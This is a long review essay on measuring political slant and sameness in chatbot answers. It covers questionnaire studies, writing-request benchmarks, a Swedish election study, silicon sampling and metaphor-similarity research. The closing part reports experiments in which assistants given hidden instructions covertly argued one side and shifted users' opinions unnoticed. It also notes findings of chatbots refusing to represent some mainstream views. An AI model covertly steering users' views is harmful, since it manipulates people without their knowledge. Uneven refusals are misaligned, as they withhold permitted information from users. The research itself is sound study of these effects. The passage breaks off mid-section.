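Suppose users ask three chatbots whether Sweden should introduce a wealth tax. The first lists arguments for and against, the second declines to discuss politics, and the third recommends a low tax on very large fortunes. All three replies might seem moderate, but only the third takes a centrist position. The first is balanced but takes no position, and the second gives the user no information about the tax.

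Tests often fail to distinguish these behaviours. A questionnaire with no neutral option treats both the list and the refusal as invalid answers. A test that scores texts from −2 (against) to +2 (for) gives the list a zero, and a chatbot that writes half its texts for the tax and half against it also averages zero. The centrist recommendation might also score zero, or +1 as qualified support.

Santurkar and colleagues argue that any response, including a refusal, encodes an opinion. That seems too strong for a chatbot that refuses every political request, but refusals can create a slant if they mostly affect one side's views. Motoki and colleagues found that ChatGPT repeatedly refused to generate content representing certain mainstream perspectives, citing concerns about misinformation and bias.

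### Why questionnaires mislead

Many claims that chatbots lean left rest on questionnaires such as the Political Compass. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann et al., 2024) reviewed 12 studies that had given this test to language models. Ten of the studies used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the test's four answers, which run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

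The researchers then gave the test's 62 statements to ten models without forcing them to choose. Four of the models, including three versions of GPT, never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model gave invalid answers about a quarter of the time. Of 100 invalid answers the researchers read, 63 argued both sides, 22 argued one side and only 6 refused. Forcing a choice therefore mostly replaces balanced answers with opinions. One of the prompts the researchers used to force a choice said that the user would lose their job and a grandmother would die if the model didn't choose.

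Small changes in the prompt's wording also shifted the results. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social scale when asked how it "perceives" each statement, but −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state" its opinion. Those two results are farther apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump are on the test's chart for the 2020 election.

The researchers also had GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about the statements. On about a third of the statements, the models mostly agreed when answering multiple-choice questions but mostly disagreed in the texts they wrote. The reverse never happened, which suggests that the multiple-choice format encouraged agreement. On economic statements, about two thirds of the changes were from a left-leaning position to a right-leaning one.

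Both models, though, stayed in the left-wing, libertarian quarter of the chart across all ten multiple-choice wordings. The questionnaire may therefore show the direction of a slant correctly but measure its size unreliably, and a claim about the median needs both the direction and the size.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* asked 43 models questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The order and labels of the options largely determined the answers. For example, models tended to choose whichever option was labeled A. When the researchers shuffled the options, the answers were close to random. A model that answers at random will look most like whichever group's answers are most evenly divided among the options, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model represents that group.

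A questionnaire also doesn't measure how a model treats other people's writing. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models label the politics of news articles. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content.

### Testing what people ask chatbots to write

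Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, tried to measure slant in the kinds of writing people request. They started with 1.77 million opening messages from real conversations with chatbots and filtered them for political content. From these they extracted 212 issues, such as capitalism and AI regulation. They also extracted 3,916 writing requests, removing the subject but keeping oddities such as the misspelling in "write me a poeem about". They then combined every issue with every request, in neutral, positive and negative versions, to produce 2,490,576 prompts.

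A language model then sorts each reply into one of six categories: only pro, mostly pro, neutral or ambivalent, mostly con, only con, and refusal. This separates refusals from balanced answers, although the neutral category can still include centrist opinions.

In November 2024 the researchers tested eight models on a smaller set of the prompts. Each model gave the same kind of reply at least half the time on more than 70% of the neutrally worded issues. GPT-4o-mini was mostly neutral on 69 issues and mostly took a side on 111. It wrote neutrally about "the ethics of abortion" but favourably about "the use of gender-inclusive language" and "the reduction of carbon emissions", although Americans disagree about all three. Part of this difference may come from how the issues are named. An essay about a goal, such as "the reduction of carbon emissions", will more naturally be favourable than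 an essay about a debate, such as "the ethics of abortion".

For 20 of the issues, the researchers could compare the models with American voters who had answered questions on iSideWith, a political website. They scored each policy by subtracting the share of voters or texts against it from the share in favour. On average, the models' scores were about 0.3 from Democrats' and 0.8 from Republicans', and they were closer to Democrats' on all but three issues. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly divided, at −0.04, while the models scored around −0.5.

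The models also took more extreme positions than either party's voters on ten of the issues, but that doesn't prove they were far from the median. If 55% of voters support a policy, their score is +0.10. A model that supports the policy in every text scores +1 and looks far more extreme, yet it agrees with the median voter. The voter scores also come from people who chose to visit a website, and they may not resemble other voters of the same party.

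### Six models and eight Swedish parties

Sweden has eight parties in its parliament, so it offers more positions to compare a model with than the United States does. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues adapted IssueBench for the Swedish election of September 2026 in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026). They combined 107 policy propositions with 77 writing tasks and three framings, and requested 148,302 texts from six models in the weeks before the vote. For 97 of the propositions, they had each party's position from online questionnaires that help voters choose a party.

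They scored the texts written in response to neutral prompts from −2 to +2 and averaged them for each proposition. They then calculated how far each model was from each party on average. A distance of 0 would mean that model and party agreed on everything, and 4 is the largest distance possible. These are the results for five of the parties, from left to right:

| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Centre Party | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
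|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.54 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.58 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.54 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Mistral Large | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.54 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.66 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, a centre-left party that has moved to the right on crime and defence. But GPT was almost exactly as close to the Centre Party, and Grok to the Moderates, the main centre-right party. For each model, the researchers compared all 28 pairs of parties. Because so many comparisons would produce some apparent differences by chance, they applied a correction that requires stronger evidence. After the correction, none of the differences was statistically significant.

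The study could not determine which party a model was closest to, but this null result doesn't mean that the models were equally close to all of them. Grok was 0.43 points further from the Left Party than from the Social Democrats, and even that difference was not statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate preference. To show that a model has no preference, the researchers would have to choose in advance the largest difference they would count as negligible, and then show that the real differences are smaller.

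In Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma draws a stronger conclusion, that the six models often land near the centre of Swedish politics. But similar distances from every party don't show that a model holds middle positions, because a model that takes no position could produce them too. The parties' positions were coded as −2, −1, +1 or +2, with no zero, so a program that wrote only neutral text would be between 1 and 2 points from every party. Every distance in the table falls within that range.

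The proposal for a third legal gender shows how much the result depends on which median is used. Three parties completely agreed with it, one disagreed and four completely disagreed, which puts the median party at −1.5. Grok scored −0.46 and the other five models averaged +0.83. The press release places Grok outside the middle ground, but on this proposal Grok was closer to the median party than the other models were on average. Its score came from 12 supportive texts, 25 neutral ones and 37 opposed.

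The wording of the prompts may have made the models look more moderate than they are. Bruinsma and colleagues' example of a neutral prompt, "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", already asks for one side. No model wrote mostly against any of the 107 propositions, which the researchers acknowledge could be due to the choice and wording of the propositions. On average, the models other than Grok supported both a third legal gender (+0.83) and repeal of the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), which are reforms in opposite directions. They also supported prison sentences for children (+0.63). If the prompts encouraged agreement with both left-wing and right-wing proposals, even a model with a strong slant could end up at a similar distance from every party.

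Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the texts, and the researchers had not finished checking its labels against human judgement. The study is most convincing on the differences between models, because all six received the same prompts. GPT wrote mostly neutral text on 77 propositions, while Grok wrote wholly supportive text on 50 and took more conservative positions than the others on migration, crime and gender.

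### Eighty per cent and seven per cent

The *Washington Post* got a very different result in June 2026, when it put political questions to six chatbots and sorted the arguments in their answers into left-leaning and right-leaning. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments:

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
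|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in the other 93% of its answers. GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Gab, a right-wing social media platform, advertises Arya as built on conservative principles, but Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

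In a 2025 study, researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford tested 24 models on 30 political topics. They asked Americans to compare pairs of answers and judge their slant, rather than classifying the answers themselves. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgements by 10,007 people. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025) reports that people perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions, and OpenAI's models as four times as slanted as Google's.

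OpenAI's models were the most slanted in both tests and Google's the least. In 2025 the raters found DeepSeek's models statistically indistinguishable from neutral, but in the *Post*'s test DeepSeek was the second most slanted. Its newer model may be more one-sided, or readers may notice less slant than a count of arguments shows.

Neither test directly measures distance from the median American. A left-leaning argument can have majority support, so a chatbot that always sided with the majority could score as left-leaning on many questions. The death penalty is a clearer case because GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek took the opposite side from the median American. Both argued against it, while Gallup's polls have shown majority support among Americans for decades.

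Gemini's balanced answers don't put it at the median either. When the *Post* asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy. Giving arguments for and against conquest would match public opinion only if the public were divided on it.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini more likely differ because of post-training and system prompts, through which developers pursue their own ideas of neutrality, than because of their training text. If a model's politics were an average of the web text that every company uses, the two should have given similar answers, not ones as far apart as 80% and 7%. Google and OpenAI don't publish their corpora, but the open corpora that Ceron and colleagues compared had nearly the same political slant. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan School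 of Information argues that developers' choices about neutrality can introduce biases beyond party politics, and wants companies to be clearer about the values behind those choices.

The training text may still explain why the one-sided answers usually lean left, even in chatbots whose owners want the opposite. It could determine which side a model favours when it takes one, while the developer determines how often the model takes a side. Alternatively, some companies may train their models on other chatbots' output, as The Decoder suggests may have happened with Grok. One company's slant could then spread to its competitors.

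The *Post*'s results also reverse part of the Swedish ranking. In the Swedish study, GPT was the most balanced model, with mostly neutral text on 77 propositions, compared with 43 for Gemini. The two tests used different languages and different versions of both models, and the *Post* asked direct questions while the Swedish researchers requested essays, speeches and social media posts. The reversal supports the recommendation Röttger and colleagues made in their study of the Political Compass, that researchers make "local rather than global claims" about models' values.

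In the Dartmouth and Stanford study, a simple instruction to be neutral reduced the slant that people perceived in a chatbot's answers. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, warns in Harrison's article that neutrality could reinforce the status quo, which is also a kind of slant. For example, one of Google's models gave a neutral answer on the death penalty that presented both sides and concluded there was no widespread consensus. If such an answer persuades people to leave the law alone, it helps those who support the current law.

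### The average person in the World Values Survey

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about religion, family, trust, politics and other subjects. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) sampled 1,000 answers from an OpenAI model to each of 262 survey questions and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The model's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group including Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. They were furthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

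For each nation, the researchers calculated how closely the model's answers followed the national averages from question to question. Across the 49 nations with data, this similarity had a correlation of −0.70 with an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States. The model generally matched a nation less well the more that nation's culture differed from America's.

In another task, the researchers asked the model to list ten ways an average person might complete a sentence beginning "I am". Although the prompt asked for an average person, the model answered as people in Western countries tend to, mostly listing personal characteristics. People elsewhere more often describe themselves through family and social roles.

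Although the model was closest to Western countries, it was an outlier compared with all the national populations on two of the survey's 20 main patterns of variation. Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, found no group that models consistently matched. On each topic, the answers varied little and resembled those of only a narrow part of society, but that part changed at random from one topic to the next. They call this pattern "machine bias" to distinguish it from a bias towards a particular social group.

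The two findings are compatible. Suppose a model answers like young Swedes on religion, elderly Canadians on trust and middle-aged Germans on work. Over the whole survey, its answers will be closest on average to those of rich Western countries, but no social group in any of them gives that combination of answers. This is the problem of Quetelet's average man again, so a good match with a country's averages is weak evidence that a model represents anyone who lives there.

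*Whose Values Prevail?* (Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models favour particular populations or have response patterns of their own, by comparing GPT-3.5 Instruct with people in 64 countries and territories on 47 survey questions. The model matched richer and more Western populations better, and wealth predicted the match more strongly than being Western did. It also represented East Asia and Russia fairly well. Telling the model to act as an average person from a particular country improved the match slightly but didn't remove the bias.

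They chose an old model because newer ones such as GPT-4 refused to answer more often and tended to put extreme probabilities on single answers, which made them hard to compare with a divided public. Other studies have found a similar lean, including in newer models. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), whose later version covers five OpenAI models up to GPT-4o, found that all five resembled English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked one multilingual model for moral judgements in several languages. Its answers varied with the language but still fitted rich Western countries best.

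Tunguz, a technology investor, describes a newer test in which *The Economist* gave the survey to 25 frontier models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.6 Flash. Most landed among the more secular and individualistic positions, far from most national populations and surprisingly far from one another. The newspaper's map reduces each model to two scores, so it can't show whether current models still resemble a different group on each topic, as Boelaert and colleagues found with older ones.

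## Are models' answers more alike than people's, and does averaging explain it?

Boelaert and colleagues found that a model's answers to a survey question vary little, even where people disagree. Chatbots from different companies can also give the same answer as one another, so someone who finds one chatbot repetitive may not get different answers by switching to another.

Sameness is harmless when a question has one right answer. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) notes that post-training is meant to make replies more accurate and less toxic, which reduces the range of likely replies. The paper considers the loss of variety harmful when people encounter a narrower range of viewpoints as a result. Researchers therefore study requests with many good answers, such as requests for a metaphor, the name of a tree or a position in philosophy.

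### Measuring sameness

Most studies compare answers using embeddings. A program turns each whole answer into a vector, and the researchers calculate the cosine similarity between pairs of vectors. This method can detect similarity between differently worded answers, but it also responds to topic, length and style. Two short, polite paragraphs about time will therefore score fairly high even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief.

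Exact matching removes the need to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. The researcher asks for a single word and counts how often the same word comes back. This works only for very short answers.

Researchers can also summarise a set of answers by its effective number:

effective number = exp(−sum of p × ln p)

Here p is the share of each different answer. Five equally common answers have an effective number of 5. If one answer has 90% and ten others have 1% each, the effective number is about 1.7. A figure near 2 can therefore mean two equally common answers, or one dominant answer and many rare ones.

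### "Time is a river"

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots. For 100 of these, they sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models produced the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

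Their best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional chart, the 1,250 answers from 25 models seemed to form two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. A later version of the paper more cautiously calls these "two visually prominent regions".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the request with 15 newer models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Some answers offered several metaphors, so these figures add up to more than 100%. Among the 617 answers with only one, 85.1% used a river and the effective number of comparisons was 1.86, which reflects one dominant metaphor and a long tail of rare ones rather than two clusters.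 In the original researchers' data, from 43 models, a river appeared in 90.2% of the answers and weaving in only 3.3%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested 11 other topics, including love, food and the internet. Answers about time were among the least varied, so time was an unusually favourable example for showing that models' answers are alike.

Schaeffer and colleagues' more general objection is to the baseline that makes a similarity of 0.8 look high. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Almost any two answers to the same request would score higher than that. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Pairs of answers from the same model in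 the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so answering the same request explains some of the measured similarity but not all of it.

For each request, Jiang and colleagues also pooled all the models' answers and picked out the 50 most similar, which came from about eight different models on average. That number would be one if each model had its own distinct answers, and about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. Eight is somewhat closer to the figure for distinct models, and there is no human figure to compare it with.

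The biggest gap in the original study is that it has no human comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of human writers might also use that metaphor most of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by paying people online to write metaphors, but they didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Comparing models with people

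*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers with people's, using 390 requests in 13 languages that volunteers had already answered for an open dataset. Most requests had about three human answers, and the researchers sampled 50 answers to each from 23 models. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.657 for answers from two people.

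That comparison is between one model and several people, because nobody can ask a person the same question 50 times and get independent answers. The researchers defend it by arguing that most people hear from many other people but consult the same chatbot. A closer comparison is between different models and different people, and the models' answers were still more alike than the people's, with an average similarity of 0.750. So switching models gives a user more variety than asking one model again, but less than asking another person.

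Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than answers from different models. Even in Basque, repeated answers from a single model were more alike than people's, though by a smaller margin than in any other language. Different models' answers may have varied more in Basque partly because some small models wrote incoherent text, and incoherent answers don't resemble one another.

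Davey and colleagues checked their result without embeddings by counting how many four-character sequences two answers shared. The overlap was 0.275 for two answers from the same model and 0.133 for answers from two people. The models' answers were about four times as long as people's, but cutting every answer to 500 characters hardly changed the gap.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) tested for exact matches by asking 105 models to name one thing in each of 96 categories, repeating each request eight times. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. In 28 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. When Parikh asked for any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

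Earlier psychology experiments had asked people to list examples of 20 of these categories, and Parikh compared the models' answers with the first example each person gave. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. Only 31% of people named an oak first. Counting repeated answers from each model could exaggerate the difference, so Parikh also gave each model a single vote in the 14 categories with full human data. The effective number of answers was then 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for people.

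The people were American undergraduates from about 2004, so a broader group would probably have given more varied answers. Their shared background explains the clearest exception, which came when they were asked to name a country. 66% of them named the United States, while the models named it only twice in 820 answers.

People in experiments follow instructions, which may make their answers more alike than usual. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, avoided this by using passages that people had highlighted for their own purposes in 120 web documents. They had 18 models rank the sentences in the same documents by importance. They then measured how many more choices two models, or two readers, shared than the position and length of the sentences would predict.

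A typical document had 70 sentences, and each model or reader chose 14. Two readers shared about 4.1 of their choices, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 8.7. After the correction for position and length, the overlap was 0.6 sentences for the readers and 2.8 for the two models. Those two models agreed unusually closely; the median pair of models had a corrected overlap of 9.3% of the sentences chosen, compared with 4.0% for two readers.

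The size of this difference depends on the method. The researchers used each model's highest-ranked sentences, but readers hadn't ranked their highlights, so when a reader had marked more than the required number, the researchers chose among them at random. When they also chose at random from the sentences picked by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, the gap between these models and the readers halved. The models were also given a task, unlike the readers. Asking a model to predict what readers would highlight, instead of choosing what was important, greatly changed its choices, so some of the agreement between models probably comes from their shared instructions.

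There is no clear trend over time. Nakayashiki and Watanabe found that models from 2026 agreed with each other much more than models from 2024 did, but the newer models in their sample were also more often large commercial ones. In the one-word test, newer releases became more conventional in the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen families, while several recent Claude models became less so. In *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) found that newer models gave more varied information than older ones, but still less varied information than a web search.

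### Two hundred and seventy-seven simulated philosophers

Some researchers save money by using models in place of survey participants, a method they call silicon sampling. They give a model a description of a person, ask it to answer as that person would, and repeat this for everyone in the sample. If the simulated people agree with one another more than the real ones do, the survey will overstate how much people agree.

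Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, tested this with philosophers, who disagree a great deal and have answered detailed surveys about their views. The researchers gave seven models the profiles of 277 real philosophers, including their specialisms and where they earned their doctorates, and asked 100 questions about topics such as free will, God and capital punishment. They scored each answer from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept) and calculated the variance, a measure of how widely the answers spread.

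The average variance per question was 0.062 for the real philosophers and 0.026 to 0.043 for the models, so the philosophers' variance was 1.4 to 2.4 times as high. On the paper's project page, Shi and Haupt report a larger ratio, 1.8 to 3.6, apparently because they coded the answers differently. On ten questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer for every philosopher it simulated.

Two features of the study may affect the size of this difference. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so only the profiles could produce disagreement. The real philosophers also answered about a fifth of the questions on average, while the models answered from a third to two thirds or more, so the two sets of answers don't cover the same combinations of people and questions.

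The simulated philosophers were also more stereotyped than the real ones. In a survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour Aristotle's view of practical reason. In the models' answers, the gap averaged 69 points. The strongest correlation between a philosopher's background and a particular view was 0.29 in that survey and 0.57 in the smaller sample, but 0.93 in GPT-5.1's answers. Converse described people acquiring beliefs in packages, and the models seem to assign a whole package based on a person's specialism.

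A researcher who checks only averages could miss this problem. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) compared simulated and real philosophers of science on 30 statements, and their average levels of agreement differed by about 9%. But a divided group can have the same average as a neutral one.

Silicon sampling, which uses a model to simulate members of a group one at a time, assumes that each answer is a random draw from the opinions of the people described. Jang and colleagues argue that repeated requests to an instruction-tuned model don't produce such draws, and that this is a more basic reason for the method's failure than gaps in the training text or biased post-training. Since GPT-4o could describe distributions that it couldn't sample from, a researcher might do better to ask a model how a group divides on a question than to simulate its members.

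### Where the sameness comes from

Many researchers blame preference tuning for the similarity of models' answers. Parikh cites work by Kirk and colleagues showing that training on human feedback reduces the variety of a model's output, and by GX-Chen and colleagues showing that common versions of this training optimize towards a distribution with a single peak. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with scores from the kind of reward program used in preference tuning. The scores matched people's ratings less well when the answers were about equally good or when people disagreed about them. Training on such scores could push a model towards one of several equally good answers.

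Fortier and colleagues instead think that the sameness begins in pretraining and that instruction tuning reveals it. They examined two open model families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of post-training. On most requests, a model's answers had an average similarity above 0.7 after instruction tuning, and later stages raised it only modestly. A similarity of 0.7 is weak evidence of sameness by itself, because Schaeffer and colleagues found the same level between answers with different ideas. Still, the modest later increase shows that preference tuning caused little of the measured similarity in these models.

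Parikh's exact-match test gives a similar result. This table shows how often three open models gave the answer that was most common among the 105 models:

| Model | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning | After further reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

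The largest increase in each case came with instruction tuning, but part of it reflects the model learning to answer questions at all. Parikh therefore compared the probabilities that base models gave to about six leading answers in each category. These models ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, so the preference for that answer was largely there before post-training.

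Fortier and colleagues tested whether instruction tuning could create such a preference. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors on unrelated topics. None of the examples suggested what to compare time, doubt or language to, but the tuned model still developed a favourite comparison for each. When they added one example that used the model's existing favourite, that comparison's share of the answers rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich had no effect.

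They conclude that instruction tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. That is too strong, because the model learned an unlikely metaphor about time from only five to seven copies. Commercial datasets contain far more examples and may well repeat some phrases. Parikh's word test provides a possible example. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never answered "serendipity" in 199 valid attempts, but the instruction-tuned version did so 14% of the time. The word appears in 395 of the 2.15 million instruction-tuning examples. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning then reduced its share to 2%, so later training can also make a popular answer less common.

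Both explanations may be partly right. Pretraining makes some answers more likely than others, instruction tuning strengthens those preferences, and preference tuning may strengthen them further, by an amount that depends on the developer's method. When Shi and Haupt preference-tuned a Llama model on philosophers' real answers, the relations between its answers to different questions became more realistic, but the model gave every simulated philosopher the same answer on 15 questions.

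Developers' choices affect how much a model's answers vary. DeepSeek built two versions of its V3 model on the same base. In Parikh's test, one gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, and the other did so in 7. Researchers can't inspect the intermediate versions of most commercial models, so the evidence about which training stage matters most comes mainly from open models.

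### Does averaging explain it?

If "averaging" means combining the habits of millions of authors, it should produce variety. About 31% of people named an oak first, so a model that reproduced their answers would say "oak" about 31% of the time and name other trees the rest of the time. Adding more authors with different favourite trees to the corpus would make that model's answers more varied. The actual models said "oak" 95% of the time.

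The only kind of average that applies here is the mode, the most common answer. There is no mean, because no tree is halfway between an oak and a maple, and no median, because trees have no natural order that would put one in the middle.

When Parikh gave each model one vote, models and people had the same top answer in only 5 of the 14 categories. The models' favourite was the most common word in written English, out of the answers they gave, in only 14 of the 96 categories. When Parikh asked for a vegetable, for example, "carrot" made up 92% of the 828 answers, while "potato", a more common word, appeared only 4 times. If models had chosen among their answers in proportion to how common the words are, the favourite would have had an average share of 12%, but its actual average was 63%.

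These tests don't rule out that models give the most common answer from their corpus. Parikh counted words rather than answers, and a word that is rare overall can still be the most common answer to a particular question. Fortier and colleagues' preliminary check found that frequency in the corpus alone didn't predict which comparisons would dominate. Something else must help determine which answer a model gives most often, but nobody has yet established what.

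Whatever the cause, the models rarely gave the less common answers. When asked for a fruit, people said orange first 14% of the time, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers were orange. For vegetables, tomato made up 11% of people's answers and 0.2% of the models'. A model that always gives the most common answer makes it unanimous even if only a plurality of people gave it, and the model can do this without having learned anything false about the people who answered differently.

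Users can still get rare answers by asking for them, but a request for something different often produces the standard example of something different. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea fell from 48% of the answers they could classify to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could have been due to chance. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were "durian".

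### From trees to political opinions

A political question differs from a request to name a tree because developers have policies about politics. They may train a chatbot to present both sides of an argument, but they have no reason to balance which trees it names. In the *Washington Post*'s test, GPT-5.5 was far more one-sided than Gemini, even though both companies' models mostly gave the same answers as other models in the one-word test. Models that answer alike in everyday language may therefore still treat politics differently.

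Sameness within a model carries over better to writing requests. In Röttger and colleagues' study of such requests, models mostly repeated the same kind of reply on a given political issue. But consistent replies aren't necessarily one-sided. A chatbot that always supports a policy is as repetitive as one that always lists the arguments on both sides, but only the first leaves out the policy's opponents. Measures of sameness can't distinguish between the two, so researchers also need to know what the repeated answer is.

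The format of a question can change models' answers about both painters and politics. When Parikh's models were asked to name a painter in one word, the most common answer was "Picasso", but without the one-word limit it was Vincent van Gogh. In the Political Compass experiments, some stances also changed between multiple-choice answers and longer texts. A test that allows only one word or one choice may therefore make a model's answer look more fixed than it is.

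Questions about values provide more direct evidence. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) put 119 positions to eight models, which were unanimous on 53 and disagreed mainly in a few areas. The unanimity would be worrying if those 53 positions divide the public, but unremarkable if nearly everyone accepts them. In Shi and Haupt's study, the models' answers differed most from the real philosophers' on five questions, including those on politics and capital punishment.

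*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated people's answers with real ones from the World Values Survey. The simulated answers always varied less. Their standard deviation was, on average, 23% or 24% of the real one, depending on the method used to generate them. On seven questions about ethics and one about immigration, every simulated person gave the same answer.

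## Do models pass their slant and sameness on to the people who use them?

In the critical sense, ideas count as ideology only if they help keep a social order in place. A slant in a model's answers, however clear, would therefore not qualify if it had no effect on anyone. A model could have an effect by changing what its users think. It could also change what they write, and so what other people read, without changing their opinions.

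A chatbot that persuades people isn't necessarily ideological in this sense, because talking people into a radical reform would undermine the existing order. A chatbot could also support that order without changing anyone's mind, since people who already accept an arrangement only need to go on accepting it.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue and had hidden instructions to argue that social media is either good or bad. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other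 direction.

In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effect size was 0.22, less than half the 0.5 for the posts themselves, so people may have written things they didn't fully believe. Few users noticed the slant. Even when the assistant argued against their view, only 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

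Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later extended this work to political questions. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes their two experiments, which had 2,582 participants. In the first, an assistant suggested arguments for standardised testing in schools. On a five-point scale, its users ended up nearly half a point closer to that position than people who wrote alone. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing and moved less, so new information can't explain the whole effect. The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting by felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, and warning people about the bias didn't reduce the shift.

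According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, even participants who accepted none of the autocomplete suggestions shifted their views. That result is harder to interpret because participants chose whether to accept suggestions, and those who accepted none may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Both teams deliberately made their assistants one-sided and measured opinions only in the short term. They showed that a slant can pass from a model to its users, but not how much passes in ordinary use.

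### Eight weeks or one conversation

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters from three American states use it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants' chatbots had a hidden instruction to argue against their user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used the chatbot without this instruction. At the end, some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

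| Shift towards the chatbot's side | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| On a three-question scale | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
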